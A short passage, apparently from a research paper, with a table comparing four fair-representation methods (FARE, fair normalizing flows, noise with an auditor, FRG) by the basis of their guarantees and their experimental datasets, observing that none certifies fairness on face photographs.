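None of the four papers that propose these methods demonstrates a certificate on photographs of faces.

| Method | What its guarantee relies on | Data in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| FARE | A small number of possible outputs | US census records, health records |
| Fair normalizing flows | Known densities for each group | Simulated points, tables of personal data |
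| Noise with an auditor | Short latents and strong noise | Simulated spirals, pictures of shapes, census and health records |
| FRG | An adversary that no classifier can beat | US census records, health records |

The pictures of shapes come closest to faces, but they are 64 × 64 black-and-white images generated from six known settings, such as size and position. Öztürk and colleagues work with faces but offer no certificate.
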